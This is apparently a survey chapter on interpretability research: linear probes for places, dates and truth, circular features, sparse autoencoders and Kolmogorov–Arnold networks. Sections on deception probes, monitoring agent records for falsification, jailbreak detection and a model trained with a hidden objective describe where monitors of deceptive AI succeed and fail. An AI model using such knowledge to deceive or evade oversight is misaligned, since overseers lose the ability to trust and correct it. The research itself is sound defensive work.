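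Nobody appears to have turned a language model from 2026, or even a large part of one, into readable code. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that methods for explaining models have fallen behind what the models can do, and warns that the gap may widen as models grow. Michaud and colleagues listed extending MIPS to transformers as future work. For GPT-J, a 2021 model, researchers can describe the numbers before and after an addition, but they can't yet write the line of code that adds them.

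## How language models lay out facts and concepts

Kantamneni and Tegmark could look for a helix in GPT-J because numbers have an obvious order. In 2023 and 2024, Tegmark and his students also searched language models' activations for facts and concepts that come with no formula, such as where a city is or whether a sentence is true. This work matters for his plan to turn networks into verified programs. A program needs variables, and researchers have to find a network's variables because nobody chooses them in advance.

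### Probes and what they can show

A probe is a simple model that researchers train to read one piece of information out of a network's activations. To probe for latitude, they run thousands of place names through a language model and record the activations a₁, a₂ and so on at one layer. They then choose weights w₁, w₂ and so on, and a constant b, so that the formula

latitude ≈ w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + b

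fits most of the places as closely as possible, and test it on the others. The language model itself does not change. The usual score is R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always guesses the average scores 0.

A high probe score shows that the information can be read out of the activations. It takes more evidence to show that the network represents the information in a simple form, because a complicated probe may compute much of the answer itself. To show that the network uses the information, researchers have to experiment on the network. For example, the activations for "Springfield" might reveal that the word has eleven letters, even if that never affects what the model writes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that probing flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a large catalogue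 of information present in networks, but the survey urges researchers to be careful about what they conclude from its presence.

A probe's score is also hard to interpret without something to compare it with. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) proposes a floor, the best score possible from some simple part of the input, and a ceiling, the best score possible from all of it. In one test, a probe's R² fell from 0.64 to 0.40 on a new kind of data, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The probe covered 78% of the distance between floor and ceiling on the old data and 82% on the new, so the drop in R² did not show that the network had stopped representing the information. Garg also re-examined four influential studies of language models, including work on geography and truth. Some of their claims held up, but the input text alone largely explained others.

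Linear probes suit the linear representation hypothesis, which has two parts. The first is that each concept, or feature, corresponds to one direction in the space of activations. The second is that a model's activations x are a sum of a few of these,

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …,

where v₁ is the direction for one feature and f₁ is how strongly it is present. For any given input, most of the f's are zero. A space with 4,096 dimensions has room for only 4,096 directions that are exactly perpendicular, but for far more that are nearly so. A model could therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, at the cost of some interference between them. Researchers call this superposition.

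### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Gurnee and Tegmark tried to extract a map of the world from Llama 2, a family of language models from Meta. They collected six lists of names, ran each name through the models and trained linear probes on the activations at the name's last token (a word or part of a word). The scores below are for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, on names that were not used to train the probes.

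| Names | Number | Probe predicts | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | Latitude and longitude | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | Latitude and longitude | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | Latitude and longitude | 0.359 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | Year of death | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | Release date | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines | 28,389 | Publication date | 0.746 |

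The scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and larger models scored higher. Gurnee and Tegmark also trained more powerful probes, small neural networks with 256 neurons. These scored 0.926 on places worldwide, but on three of the other lists they did slightly worse than the linear probes. The models therefore seem to hold little of this information in a form that a linear probe cannot read.

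Gurnee and Tegmark recognised that the location information might come from the probe rather than the model. The model might have one direction for "is in France", another for "is in Brazil", and so on, without representing where these countries are. A probe could learn a latitude weight of about 46 for France and −10 for Brazil. It would place every town at the centre of its country and score very well, even though the countries' locations came only from its training labels.

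To test for this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes with every place in one country left out, then used the probes to locate those places. The error was the fraction of other places the probe put closer to the true location, so random guessing gives 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing from the probe's training data. The probes usually put the missing country in the right direction from the others but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark took this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude. They acknowledged that a hierarchy of membership features, not necessarily following national borders, could produce the same result.

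They also looked for evidence that the model uses this information. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they found individual neurons whose weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They fixed the output of one such "time neuron" at different values while the model completed sentences saying that a song, a film or a book was written in "19…". This changed the predicted decade in all three cases. When they set a "space neuron" to zero, the model's predictions worsened most in passages about climate, where it had to name the climate type of a tropical town. These experiments show that single neurons affect a few predictions, but they don't show that the model uses an internal map.

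In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) asked how much of the map is available without a language model. Static word embeddings give each word one fixed list of numbers, computed from the words that often appear near it. For each name in Gurnee and Tegmark's data, Barenholtz averaged the lists for its words, then trained the same kind of probe on these averages. Another set of embeddings, from Wikipedia2Vec, has a separate list for each Wikipedia article, so two people or places with the same name don't share one.

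| Source of the numbers | R² for latitude / longitude | Typical error | R² for year of death | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings (GloVe), averaged | 0.48 / 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.54 | 175 years |
| One vector per Wikipedia article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.80 | 109 years |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 0.89 / 0.90 | 758 km | 0.82 | 84 years |

Llama 2 is clearly better at placing cities, but most of its lead over word embeddings comes from identifying the right country. Assigning every place its country's average position scores at least 0.96. When Barenholtz replaced each of Llama's predictions with its average prediction for that country, the score for latitude rose from 0.88 to 0.93, so the differences Llama predicted between places within a country made its latitude predictions less accurate overall. No method could place a continent that was missing from the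 training data.

Some of the evidence favours Gurnee and Tegmark. Within countries, the correlation between predicted and true latitude was 0.35 for Llama 2 and 0.06 for GloVe. Barenholtz also removed from Llama's activations everything that a country label could predict, and a new probe on what remained still ordered places within countries with a correlation of 0.55. The activations therefore encode some information about where places are beyond which country they are in. Barenholtz argues that a good probe score cannot establish that a language model has a model of the world, but does not claim that language models lack one.

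*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) blurs the contrast Gurnee and Tegmark had drawn between "superficial statistics" and representations that reflect the real world. How often the words for two places or two dates appear together depends mostly on how far apart the places or dates are, and a model that learns these frequencies ends up with something like a map or a timeline. Finding a map in a model therefore doesn't show that the model has learned more than the statistics of text.

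The same work finds that the maps are curved sheets and the timelines are curved lines, although linear probes can still read them. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reused two of Gurnee and Tegmark's lists to fit a curve to release dates in Llama 2 and a surface to places in the United States. Gurnee and Tegmark's study gives strong evidence that places and dates can be read out of the model, and good evidence that simple probes are enough. Its evidence that the model uses them is limited to a few neurons.

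### Days of the week on a circle

Curved layouts are hard to reconcile with the idea that every feature is a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) disputed that part of the linear representation hypothesis but kept the claim that representations are sums of features. Since two separate features also fill a plane, they needed a test for whether a feature is really two-dimensional. They call a feature reducible if its coordinates can be rotated and shifted so that they fall into two groups that are either statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude might be independent, for example, and features for different dog breeds might never be active together. Points on a circle are not reducible, because however the axes are turned, one coordinate must be zero when the other is at its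 maximum.

Engels and colleagues searched for such features with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary items that pointed in similar directions and scored each group by how irreducible it was. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the days of the week ranked 9th, the years of the twentieth century 15th and the months 28th. The days, years and months each lay in order around a circle.

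Engels and colleagues then tested whether models compute with the circles, using prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 such questions about days and 125 of 144 about months. Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143 right. GPT-2 also has the circles but got only 8 and 10 right, which for days is about what guessing would achieve, so having the circles is evidently not enough to do the arithmetic.

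The researchers then changed the position on the circle in the two models that could do the task. In the prompt about Monday, for example, they could replace Monday's point with Thursday's and set the rest of the activations at that word to their average over all the prompts. A model that relies on the circle should now favour Saturday. In the early layers, this worked almost as well as copying in all the activations from a prompt that really said Thursday. When they tried points inside and outside Mistral's circle, the answer depended mainly on the angle. This is much stronger evidence that the models use the circle than a probe can give, because only the circle carried information about the new day.

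Changing the point on the circle would change the answer whether a model adds by moving around the circle or by using ordinary numbers, so this effect leaves open how the models add. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a finding by Feucht and colleagues that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cycles such as the days of the week. A model could read the starting day off the circle, convert it to a number, add to it, and convert the result back into a day.

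Engels and colleagues also tested whether positions between two days on the circle represent times between them. When they gave Mistral phrases such as "very late on Monday", the point for Monday moved slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested a continuous representation of time. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the effect in Llama 3.1 8B but found that it was small. Clock times moved the points by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart, and phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", moved the points about as much as clock times did. Gupta and colleagues then had the model complete sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activations halfway along the circle to the next day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move in a different direction, which separates early from late times, changed it by one to two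 hours.

Gupta and colleagues also made small changes to the activations at points all around the circle. The later layers responded least near the seven days and most between them. The same pattern held inside and outside the circle, forming the seven "spokes" of the title. When a prompt expressed uncertainty between two days, the point moved inwards along one day's spoke instead of settling between the two. Activations from nearly 50,000 snippets of web text also formed seven clusters after the researchers subtracted the shift that each snippet's earlier words caused equally for every day.

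This corrects the claim about continuous time, but not the claim that days need two dimensions, because Engels and colleagues' definition does not require a continuous feature. Gupta and colleagues tested only days, which are discrete, and left continuous quantities such as colour for later work. Engels and colleagues could not explain why they had found so few interpretable features of this kind. Circles may be unusual, or their method may miss layouts in more than two dimensions.

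### A direction for truth

If a language model internally represents whether a statement is true, that representation might help detect when the model writes something false. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark looked for such a representation in Llama 2. Earlier probes had seemed to find one, but Levinstein and Herrmann objected in 2023 that these failed on statements containing the word "not". The probes might have detected something that only correlated with truth in their training data.

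Marks and Tegmark wrote simple, uncontroversial statements on varied topics, such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam" and "Eighty-one is larger than fifty-four", along with negated versions. To find where a model might store whether a statement is true, they gave it the false statement that Chicago is in Canada and copied in activations from the same sentence about Toronto, one position at a time. The activations that mattered were at the city's name, at the end of the statement, including its full stop, and at the place where the model gives its answer.

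When Marks and Tegmark plotted these activations for one topic at a time, true and false statements separated clearly in the two larger models. But in the 13-billion-parameter model, the line separating true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the line for the negated statements, at least in some layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models represent both truth and how closely two things are associated. Paris and France are closely associated in both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France", but only the first statement is true. Training a probe on statements together with their negations should cancel out the association, and this did improve the probe's accuracy on negated statements about another topic.

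Their method for finding the direction is very simple. If μ⁺ is the average activation over true statements and μ⁻ the average over false ones, the direction is

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻.

Logistic regression, the standard method, finds the boundary that best separates true statements from false ones. If an unrelated feature is not quite perpendicular to truth, logistic regression tilts its direction away from that feature. The tilt can help sort statements, but the resulting direction is no longer the one the model uses for truth. On new topics, the simple method was about as accurate as logistic regression in the two larger models. Probes trained only on comparisons of two numbers were more than 95% accurate on translations of Spanish words.

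To test whether the model uses the direction θ, Marks and Tegmark added θ to the activations of false statements about Spanish words and asked the model to label each statement as true or false. An effect of 0 means no change, and 1 means the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones. When the directions came from statements about cities, the effect in the 13-billion-parameter model was 0.77 for the simple method and 0.13 for logistic regression. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two were nearly equal, at 0.58 and 0.55.

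One control experiment weakens the result. Marks and Tegmark also made a dataset of text fragments with likely or unlikely endings, unrelated to truth. In the smaller of the two models, intervening along the direction found from this data had an effect of 0.70, almost as large as the truth direction's. They point out that true statements about Spanish words also tend to be probable, with a correlation of 0.95, so the intervention could not separate truth from probability. Their accuracy tests separate them better, because probes trained on the text fragments did worse than chance on data where true statements tend to be improbable, such as the negated statements.

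The study supports the claim that, for simple factual statements, truth can be read from larger models along a single direction in their activations. It also shows that moving activations in that direction changes a model's answers, though the control leaves some doubt about why. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that the direction could represent what is commonly believed rather than what is true, because none of their statements was controversial.

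*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) disputes the objection about negation, hypothesizing that success depends more on the language model than on the probe. It trained probes on ordinary statements and tested them on negated ones, in models up to Llama 3.1 70B, but it counted any result better than chance as a success. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) cites findings that probes trained on a single task fail on others, and that training on more than 40 varied datasets helps. It also cites evidence that a probe may not carry over between empirical, logical and fictional truth.

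### Probes for deception

Marks and Tegmark deliberately left deception out of their study. A statement can be false by mistake, and a system can mislead people without writing anything false. Researchers therefore train deception probes on activations from honest and deceptive responses, and usually score them by AUROC. This is the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gives 1.

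Deception probes often score close to 1, but the format of the test can produce such scores. *Rift* (2026) trained a probe on lies about geography in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. The lies in every subject followed the same template, so the probe may have recognized the template. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) considers four possible reasons why such probes fail under new conditions. The signal may be easy to mask, deception may involve several directions, the probe may detect something that only accompanies deception, or the training data may be too narrow. Its results support the last explanation. After training on text in many styles, probes averaged 0.979 on unseen styles in a model with 4 billion parameters and 0.983 in one with 27 billion.

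Different kinds of deception may also need different probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that a single universal probe improved AUROC by only 0.032, while matching probes to types of deception could improve it by 0.108. The larger gain requires knowing in advance which probe suits which type. The instructions used to produce the honest and deceptive training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. The researchers advise organizations to decide which threats they care about and choose probes for those.

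A probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly in use, where honest behavior is far more common than deception and a monitor must raise few false alarms. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested probes on records of AI agents, which take actions with software tools over many turns. For falsification, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.979. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns, or about 200 false alarms in 10,000 turns, it caught 56.8% of the records that contained falsification. With the threshold set to flag 1%, it caught 18.9%.

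The agents in that test ran on Google's Gemini, but the probe read the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model processed the record of Gemini's actions. One model's activations can therefore help auditors identify falsification in another model's record. The result does not show that a probe can detect deception in the activations of the model responsible, and outsiders cannot test this if the developer keeps the model's activations private.

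## Sparse autoencoders and a negative result about them

A deception probe needs examples of deception to train on, so it can only find a concept that researchers already have in mind. A sparse autoencoder, the kind of network Tegmark's group had used to find the circle of weekdays, learns its dictionary from a model's activations without labelled examples. Researchers can then look through the dictionary, where many of the entries are recognisable concepts. The group began studying the method itself in 2024, and in 2025 its students reported that it did not help with a practical task that had seemed to suit it.

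### Why single neurons are hard to read

The simplest way to look for concepts in a language model is to check which texts activate each neuron. This sometimes works, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) explains that if a layer responds to many more features than it has neurons, the average neuron must respond to more than one. Phrases, for example, are far too numerous for each to have its own neuron. The phrase "social security" activates several neurons, each of which also responds to other phrases. Those other phrases differ from neuron to neuron, so the combined signal is strongest for "social security", although no single neuron identifies it.

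The small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) behaved similarly. Some of their neurons had one clear meaning, while others in the same layer had several.

### Three concepts in two neurons

Suppose a layer has only two neurons and must represent law, music and sport. The model can give the three concepts directions 120° apart:

law = (1, 0), music = (−0.5, 0.87), sport = (−0.5, −0.87).

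If the first neuron reads −0.5, the text could be about music or sport. If the second reads 0, it could be about law or about none of the three. A sparse autoencoder for this layer would have three dictionary items, one for each direction. Its first half, the encoder, calculates how strongly each item is present:

zⱼ = max(0, eⱼ·x + bⱼ),

where x is the list of activations, and eⱼ and bⱼ are learned weights and a learned constant. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each item's direction dⱼ by its strength and adds up the results (plus another constant, which is zero here) to get the reconstruction x̂. In the example, the encoder weights can equal the directions and the constants can be zero. A text strongly about law might give x = (2, 0). The three sums are then 2, −1 and −1, the strengths are 2, 0 and 0, and the reconstruction is exactly (2, 0).

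Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

ℓ = |x − x̂|² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …),

averaged over many activations. The first term penalizes inaccurate reconstructions. The second penalizes the use of many items, and λ sets how much. Without it, the autoencoder could describe (2, 0) equally well as 3 parts law, 1 part music and 1 part sport, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. With λ = 0.1, that description costs 0.5 and the simple one costs 0.2.

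Because of the penalty, the autoencoder also learns to make strengths slightly too low. A strength of 1.95 instead of 2 makes the reconstruction slightly wrong but lowers the total loss to 0.1975. Newer designs therefore limit the number of active items instead of penalizing their strength. TopK autoencoders, for example, keep the k largest strengths and set the rest to zero.

The example also shows why concepts must be rare. If a text is about both law and music, x is (0.5, 0.87), the encoder gives each a strength of 0.5, and the reconstruction is half as large as it should be. Real dictionaries have tens of thousands of items, or even a million, with perhaps 50 to 300 active at a time. To learn what an item stands for, researchers collect the texts on which it is most active and have a language model write a description.

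### The shape of the dictionary

If each item's direction is treated as a point, a dictionary forms a cloud of points. In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for structure in these clouds at three scales, which they named after atoms, brains and galaxies. They used dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google language model.

At the atomic scale, Li and colleagues looked for groups of four points that reflect a relation between words. If the step from "man" to "woman" is the same as the step from "king" to "queen", the four points form a parallelogram. If the steps from "Austria" to "Vienna" and from "Switzerland" to "Bern" have the same direction but different lengths, the points form a trapezoid. The first search found mostly noise. They then studied the model's own activations for word pairs with known relations, and found that word length was distorting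 the shapes, since "Switzerland" is much longer than the other three names. Removing such distractions made the shapes much clearer. But the technique they used picks out whatever best separates groups known in advance, so some improvement was likely anyway. The improvement was also in the activations, so it doesn't show that the dictionary contains these shapes.

At the brain scale, Li and colleagues recorded which of about 16,000 features were active in the same passages of 50,000 documents. They grouped the features by how often they occurred together, without using their directions, but features in the same group still tended to point in similar directions. When they made two groups, one was active mostly on computer code and mathematics and the other on English text. Adding a third group split the English text roughly into short messages and dialogue, and scientific papers. Two tests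 put the match between groups and directions 74 and 954 standard deviations above chance, which rules out a random arrangement but does not measure how sharply the groups separate.

At the galaxy scale, the cloud is wider in some directions than in others. Its variance falls as a power law from the widest axis to the narrowest, most steeply in the middle layers. The exponent is −0.47 in layer 12, which would make the variance along the 100th axis about 11% of that along the first, and −0.24 in layer 0, which would make it about a third. Li and colleagues do not explain why any of this structure forms.

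Their results raise the question of whether researchers should study single items. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) gives another reason for doubt. Models represent some concepts, such as the days of the week, along a curve. In practice, autoencoders cover such a curve with many items that each handle a small stretch and partly duplicate one another, so researchers who examine the items one at a time can miss the curve.

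### What the autoencoder leaves out

Sparse autoencoders never reconstruct their inputs perfectly. Gao and colleagues had found that the error shrinks as the dictionary grows, but levels off above zero. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this remaining error, x − x̂, in autoencoders for models from Google and Meta in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*.

They found that much of the autoencoders' error is predictable. In the layers they examined most closely, multiplying the activations by a fixed matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the error, depending on the autoencoder. The size of the error was easier to predict than the error itself, and larger autoencoders mostly had large errors on the same words as smaller ones.

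Engels and colleagues therefore split the error into the part that Bx predicts and a remainder. In the middle layers, larger dictionaries with the same number of active items left a smaller predictable part but about the same remainder. The researchers infer that the predictable part includes features that a larger dictionary would learn, while the remainder is mostly something else. To test this, they trained a new autoencoder on each part. The one trained on the remainder left 59% of the variation unexplained, against 54% for the other, and its items were slightly harder to interpret. These small differences only modestly support the idea that the two parts differ in kind.

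The remainder also affects the model's predictions. When the researchers added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to that part's size. A better method of choosing the active items reduced the total error by 3% to 5% but barely changed the remainder. Larger dictionaries alone may therefore never fully account for the activations.

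### The test on 113 datasets

No one has a list of a language model's true concepts to check a dictionary against. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued that a good dictionary should at least help with a practical task, and they chose probing as the task. If a dictionary contains the right concepts, a probe that uses only a few of its items should be less likely to pick up irrelevant patterns, especially when the training data are poor.

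They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes-or-no question, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether an athlete plays basketball. For each dataset, they trained a linear probe on the 16 or 128 dictionary items whose average strength differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples. The competing methods worked directly on the activations and included logistic regression, with and without first compressing the activations to a few main directions, nearest neighbours (which copies the answers of the most similar examples), decision trees and small neural networks.

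With so many methods, one of them will do best on any dataset by luck, so Kantamneni and colleagues chose methods without looking at the test data. For each dataset, they picked the method that did best on separate validation data and recorded its test score, then repeated this with autoencoder probes added to the options. With up to 1,024 training examples and no special difficulties, they ended up picking an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and adding these probes lowered the average test score slightly.

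They then made the task harder in four ways.

| Condition | What changed | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | Number of training examples | 2 to 1,024 |
| Class imbalance | Share of "yes" examples | 5% to 95% |
| Label noise | Share of training labels flipped | 0% to 50% |
| Covariate shift | Kind of text in the test, such as a different language | 8 datasets |

On average, the autoencoder probes gave no improvement under any of these conditions. For label noise and covariate shift, validation data would have been misleading, so the researchers compared a single autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, and logistic regression did better. The main results came from Gemma 2 9B. Llama 3.1 8B gave similar results under all the conditions tried on it, which did not include covariate shift.

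In one failure, a dictionary item for living rooms identified English sentences containing "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 but scored 0.64 on French translations, because it did not respond to the French phrase at all. The item matched the English phrase much more closely than the general concept suggested by its description, "mentions of living rooms".

Autoencoders also seemed useful for finding problems in datasets. One autoencoder feature responded to ungrammatical sentences that a standard grammar dataset had labelled as correct. Another showed that the AI texts in a dataset of human and AI writing were more likely to end in a full stop. But ordinary logistic regression could reveal both problems.

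A similar thing happened with a 2024 Anthropic report that autoencoder probes slightly beat ordinary ones. When Kantamneni and colleagues used information from every word of a text, as the Anthropic team had, the share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. It fell to 8.7% once they gave the competing probes a better way of combining that information. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that promising results repeatedly disappeared in this way, and that they had wanted the autoencoders to win.

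### Google DeepMind changes course

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a similar test on a task closer to safety, detecting whether a user's request has a harmful purpose. They trained probes on ordinary requests and some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), then tested them on different datasets and new jailbreaks. Linear probes on the activations were nearly perfect, even on the new data. A probe that used a single dictionary item could not even fit the training data. A probe that used about 20 items did well on familiar data but clearly worse on new data. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

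The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions. These probes also did worse on the new data, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost relevant information. Smith and colleagues gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and suspected that their field had invested too much in the method. They still expected it to be useful for investigating puzzling behavior, and it had helped them find formatting differences that could have misled their probes.

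In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda explained that the DeepMind team had moved away from trying to understand models completely, towards methods it could test on practical tasks. The team's shift is not entirely independent confirmation of the MIT result, because Nanda was the senior author of the 113-dataset study and Rajamanoharan was a co-author.

### Whether probing was the right test

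Marks, Tegmark's co-author on the study of truth directions, objected to the conclusion in comments on the DeepMind post. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not produce better probes. The experiments test whether a classifier generalizes better when it uses only a few concepts, which is a separate question. Kantamneni and colleagues had similarly conceded that even the model's true features might give only a mild advantage.

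This objection seems right about what the experiments can establish. Ordinary probes also have an advantage because they learn from labelled examples of the exact concept being tested and have access to everything in the activations. Another reader of the post added that a model's own concept of harm may differ from the benchmark's. A probe trained on the benchmark's labels would find the benchmark's concept, but someone trying to predict the model's behavior would want the model's own. The reader suggested testing whether dictionary items predict what a model does next, such as refusing a request. Still, the simpler method works better for a company that wants to detect harmful requests now.

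Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested more directly whether autoencoders find the right features. They generated artificial activations with 100 dimensions from 3,200 known features, of which about 20 were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, the autoencoders reproduced about 71% of the variation. But three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

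For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared normal autoencoders with versions in which they fixed part of the network at random values or kept it close to those values.

| Measure | Trained normally | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Variation reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of items | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing with few items | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Precise editing of the model's knowledge | 0.72 | 0.73 |

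These results show that a good score on the usual tests is weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the model's own concepts. They do not show that dictionaries are meaningless, because the partly random versions still learned a good deal. In one of them, each direction could turn by up to 37° from its random starting point.

### Looking for the unexpected

Defenders of sparse autoencoders emphasize their use for discovering new concepts. *Position* (2025) accepts that autoencoders may do worse when people already know which concept they want, but argues that the negative results all concern such tasks. Autoencoders can suggest concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as an unknown bias in a model's decisions or an unexpected predictor of illness.

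The best-known example in safety research is an auditing exercise that Li and colleagues describe. Researchers trained a language model to have a hidden objective and challenged separate teams to find it. One team found it quickly by prompting the model to behave in worrying ways, seeing which dictionary items became active, and then finding training examples that activated the same items. Marks, who worked on the exercise, later acknowledged that searching the training data by meaning, without looking inside the model, was also a good method.

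Marks sees more promise in cases where suitable training data do not exist. For example, researchers may know that a classifier of short biographies relies on gender, but have no labelled data that separates gender from what the classifier should detect. They can read the descriptions of the dictionary items it uses and switch off those about gender. Even here, deleting gendered words from the text worked well. Marks concedes that this makes him less confident that the method will work on harder problems, but he still thinks it could solve some that other methods cannot. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, convincing uses should not be so hard to find.

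### Implications for safety

For detecting a known danger, the evidence favours an ordinary probe, which takes less compute and is usually more accurate. Autoencoders remain a reasonable way to generate ideas about unknown dangers, provided that researchers check each idea by other means, such as changing the activations and watching what the model does. Researchers should also try simpler methods first, because these have often matched autoencoders.

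The evidence is much worse for the more ambitious hope that researchers could list everything a model represents and check the list for anything dangerous, which Marks calls "enumerative safety". If a dictionary misses rare features, an auditor who finds no item for deception cannot conclude that the model lacks the concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* lists other problems, including duplicate items and dictionaries that change when training starts from different random values.

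The missing part also matters for Tegmark's plan to extract a network's knowledge and rebuild it as verified software. Dictionary items are obvious candidates for the program's variables, but even the normally trained autoencoders in Korznikov and colleagues' comparison left about 15% of the variation in the activations unexplained. A program built from those dictionaries could lack whatever the network does with that 15%.

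## Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to read an ordinary network after training. Tegmark's group also tried changing the network itself so that people could read what it had learned. *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), with Tegmark as last author, introduced the Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN. The standard network, a multilayer perceptron (MLP), has learned weights on its connections and a fixed function in its neurons. In a KAN, each connection has its own learned curve and the neurons only add. If the curves look like familiar functions, such as a sine or a square, a person can write the network as a formula.

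### The theorem

The design comes from a theorem that the Soviet mathematicians Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. According to the theorem, any continuous function of several variables on a bounded domain is a combination of one-variable functions and addition:

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φ_q(φ_q,1(x₁) + φ_q,2(x₂) + … + φ_q,n(xₙ)),

where the sum runs over q from 1 to 2n + 1. With two inputs, there are ten inner functions φ and five outer functions Φ. Each of them depends on a single variable, so you can draw it as a curve.

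Multiplication seems to need more than addition, but for positive numbers xy = exp(log x + log y), which uses only one-variable functions and a sum. An identity that works for all numbers is

xy = ½(x + y)² − ½(x² + y²).

To multiply 3 by 2, one neuron adds 3 and 2 to get 5, and another adds their squares to get 13. The outer functions turn these into 12.5 and −6.5, which add up to 6. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's four-neuron multiplier could only approximate this product, because its fixed activation function was not exactly a parabola.

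The theorem guarantees that the curves exist, but not that they are smooth. Girosi and Poggio (1989), in *Representation Properties of Networks*, called the theorem irrelevant to neural networks, partly because the inner functions are so irregular. Their graphs can even be fractal, as Kurková noted, and a short list of numbers cannot describe a fractal curve well. Kurková (1991), in *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Relevant*, replied that approximations are enough. She showed that combinations of standard neurons can approximate all the one-variable functions as closely as you like, and estimated how many neurons this takes. Ni, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, a critique of KANs, cite a 2021 proof that the outer functions can be highly irregular even if f is smooth.

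Liu and colleagues accept the objection for the theorem's own formula, which has two layers of functions, and answer that a network can have more. Take the function

exp(sin(x₁² + x₂²) + sin(x₃² + x₄²)).

*KAN: Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks* (2024) gives an example of a function that three layers can compute with smooth curves (squares, then sines, then an exponential), while two smooth layers may not be enough. Liu, Tegmark and their colleagues also expect most functions in science and daily life to be smooth and to consist of simple steps, citing a 2016 paper by Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick. The Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem therefore guarantees little about KANs, and *A Practitioner's Guide to Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) describes the design as only "loosely inspired" by it.

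### A curve on every connection

The list [2, 5, 1] describes a KAN with two inputs, five neurons in the middle and one output. A curve connects each input to each middle neuron and each middle neuron to the output, so this network has 15 curves.

Each curve is mainly a spline, a chain of cubic polynomials that join smoothly. The program divides the range of the input into G intervals and adds up G + 3 overlapping bumps, each with a learned height. A bump covers only a few neighbouring intervals, so changing its height changes only that part of the curve. The program also adds a fixed smooth function with a learned weight, which makes training easier.

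A KAN has many more parameters than an MLP of the same shape. An MLP layer from 100 neurons to 100 neurons has 10,000 weights. A KAN layer of that size has 10,000 curves, each with eight adjustable heights if it is divided into five intervals, so it has 80,000 parameters. Liu and colleagues argue that KANs usually need far fewer neurons, and a KAN layer from 10 neurons to 10 has only 800 parameters.

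A KAN can also become more accurate without new neurons. After some training, the program divides the range of each curve into more intervals, fits the new spline to the old one and continues training. When Liu and colleagues did this every 200 steps for the function exp(sin(πx) + y²), the training error fell in steps, but the error on new data eventually rose again. With 1,000 training examples and a [2, 5, 1] network, the error on new data was lowest at about 50 intervals, roughly where the number of spline coefficients approaches the number of examples.

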